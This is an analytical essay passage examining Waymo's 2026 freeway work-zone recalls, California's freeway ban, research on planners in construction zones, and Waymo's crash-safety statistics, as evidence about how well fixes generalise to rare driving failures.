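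Feldman and colleagues also extend the Good–Turing estimate to families, which they call neighbourhoods. A developer estimates the chance that the next case is outside every recorded case's neighbourhood by removing each recorded case in turn and checking whether any of the others covers it. With n recorded cases, the average squared error is on the order of 1/n. For a million trips, that allows typical errors on the order of 0.001, so the guarantee is too loose to be much use for failures as rare as those in the example. The developer also has to choose the neighbourhoods, and the theorem can't show that a fix made for one case works for the others near it.

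### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is a useful test because it owns all its driverless cars, can update them together, and must describe safety recalls to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When it began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that on freeways "the edge cases are different". An engineering director mentioned construction and police activity as examples (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), so the company knew about these hazards before they caused trouble.

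The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo last amended on 2 July. The autumn count comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises a later filing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars did the same |
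| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 cars |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updated the software |
| 25 June | Waymo's cars began returning to freeways |
| 1 October – 9 November | Waymo's cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

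Two incidents led California to ban Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

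The June update addressed work zones in general, not only particular signs or cones. Waymo improved the software's recognition of work zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a work zone, which is close to the kind of backup rule Wentworth had in mind. The update was also supposed to make cars in work zones respond better to emergency vehicles. Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned road closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

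Even so, the closed-lane incidents resumed by October. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the California regulator stressed that they came after Waymo's corrective measures. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents". Whether the update helped depends on how far the cars drove on freeways before and after it, and the recall report doesn't include mileage. The 11 incidents in the autumn would be a large improvement on the earlier 13 if the cars drove ten times as far, but if they drove about the same distance, the update did very little.

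### Which causes the filings document

In the NHTSA report, Waymo attributes the 13 entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Waymo does not say how many entries had each cause.

The misplaced priority is the clearer of the two. A car that weighs two dangers wrongly makes a bad decision even if it detects both, so more pictures of cones would not be enough to correct it. This is closest to the problem of missing context, since the error concerns the consequences of an action. But Waymo doesn't say why the priorities were wrong. Its engineers may have known how dangerous work zones are but failed to make the software act on that knowledge.

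A shortage of examples is a plausible reason for the recognition failures, but this is an inference, because Waymo does not say in the report how many work zones were in its training data or whether the cars missed unusual ones more often. The changes for planned closures suggest that the cars also lacked information that road authorities had. A road authority knows about a planned closure in advance, while a car without that information has to work it out from signs and cones.

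The report contains no evidence of missing feedback. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met nine days after the first Phoenix entry, one day after the next five, and one day after the seven in the Bay Area. It's not clear from the report who or what first alerted the committee to the entries. These failures are hard to miss, though. CBS News interviewed Elliot Slade, a passenger whose robotaxi sped up in a construction zone in May while police chased it, and video of the Interstate 280 incident circulated widely. But a car that briefly entered an empty closed lane at night might have attracted no attention, so the true number of entries could be higher.

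Research on other driving systems supports the view that recognition is only part of the problem. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of American work zones into 2,201 simulated scenes from 17 cities. It tested several planners, giving each the correct position of every object. The planners had trained on a million ordinary driving scenarios but on none of these scenes. The scores below are out of 100 and come from scenes in which other traffic does not react to the car.

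| Planner | Type | Score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto with a rule-based safety check | Hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7% |

The planners had the position of every cone, so their low scores can't be due to failed detection. They often did not make the lane changes that a temporary layout required. Hand-written rules did better than learned behaviour, so the learned planners had not generalised well from ordinary roads. Even the best score was poor, however. Ghosh and colleagues think the learned planners would benefit from better coverage of work zones in training, which developers could also provide with generated scenes. These are research planners and Waymo's is different, so the results show only that a planner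 can fail in work zones even with perfect detection.

### The same failure again, and different ones

Waymo's other recalls fit Wentworth's argument in one respect, because the failures differ in kind. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Another recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when told to, but drove on when the officer was temporarily out of its view. A better detector for work zones would not have prevented either failure.

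In Wentworth's argument, each fix works and the trouble comes from failures nobody has seen yet, but Waymo's record also includes known failures that returned after a fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. All the affected cars had received the fix by the time of the report. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, and CNA's *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

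Driving past a ramp-closure sign, driving between two cones and continuing along a closed lane could count as one kind of failure or three, depending on how broadly one defines a kind. If they are one kind, the June update didn't fully work. If they are three, it may have fixed the first two and left the third. Both possibilities slow progress in the formula, the first by lowering the share of fixes that work and the second by making the families smaller.

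A broader fix might be possible. Cones, police officers and school buses all temporarily override the normal rules of a road, so a car that was better at recognising and remembering such exceptions might handle all three better. Waymo has so far dealt with them in separate recalls. Its pause on freeway rides is also a broad fix. It prevents every failure that happens only on freeways, including those nobody has seen, but passengers lose the freeway service.

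### What the crash record covers

Despite these failures, Waymo has a very good overall safety record. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been (841 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

The number of crashes that human drivers would have had is an estimate. People do not report every minor collision, so Waymo applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains. Without any correction, the reduction would still be roughly 75%. Clubic also notes that the cars have not yet driven far enough to produce a separate figure for fatal crashes.

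Independent research mostly supports the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind a person would typically report to the police, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. IIHS also found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

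The comparison has other limits that matter more than chance. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars also tended to drive on slower streets. In Austin, where they had driven few miles, their crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. Robotaxis often travel empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This affects the injury figures more than the 68% figure, which includes crashes in which no one was hurt.

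None of these figures covers freeways. The institute's study period ended before Waymo offered driverless freeway rides, and Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. So the good record isn't evidence that the cars are safe in freeway work zones, and the work-zone entries don't contradict it.

Including freeways would not change the average much either. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents. If the incidents were independent, that record is consistent with a collision risk of up to about 24% per incident. Even at that risk, the 11 incidents would be expected to add fewer than three crashes to the 185, and the reduction would still round to 82%. Someone who watched only the average could not tell whether Waymo had fixed its cars' behaviour in work zones, just as the bank could not detect its ten unusual frauds from its overall accuracy.

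Total failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. A company that halves its failure rate but drives ten times as far has five times as many failures.

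On city streets, this evidence supports the commenters, because Waymo's system is already useful and appears safer than the average human driver despite its remaining failures. On freeways, the California regulator applied a threshold for one hazard, and Waymo did not meet it. CNA reported on 20 November that Waymo had no remedy ready for the closed-lane recall but was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

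The California regulator will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, but the published conditions do not specify a failure rate. If the cars passed 300 closures in a test without entering one, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about one in 100 on their failure rate, but only for closures like those tested.
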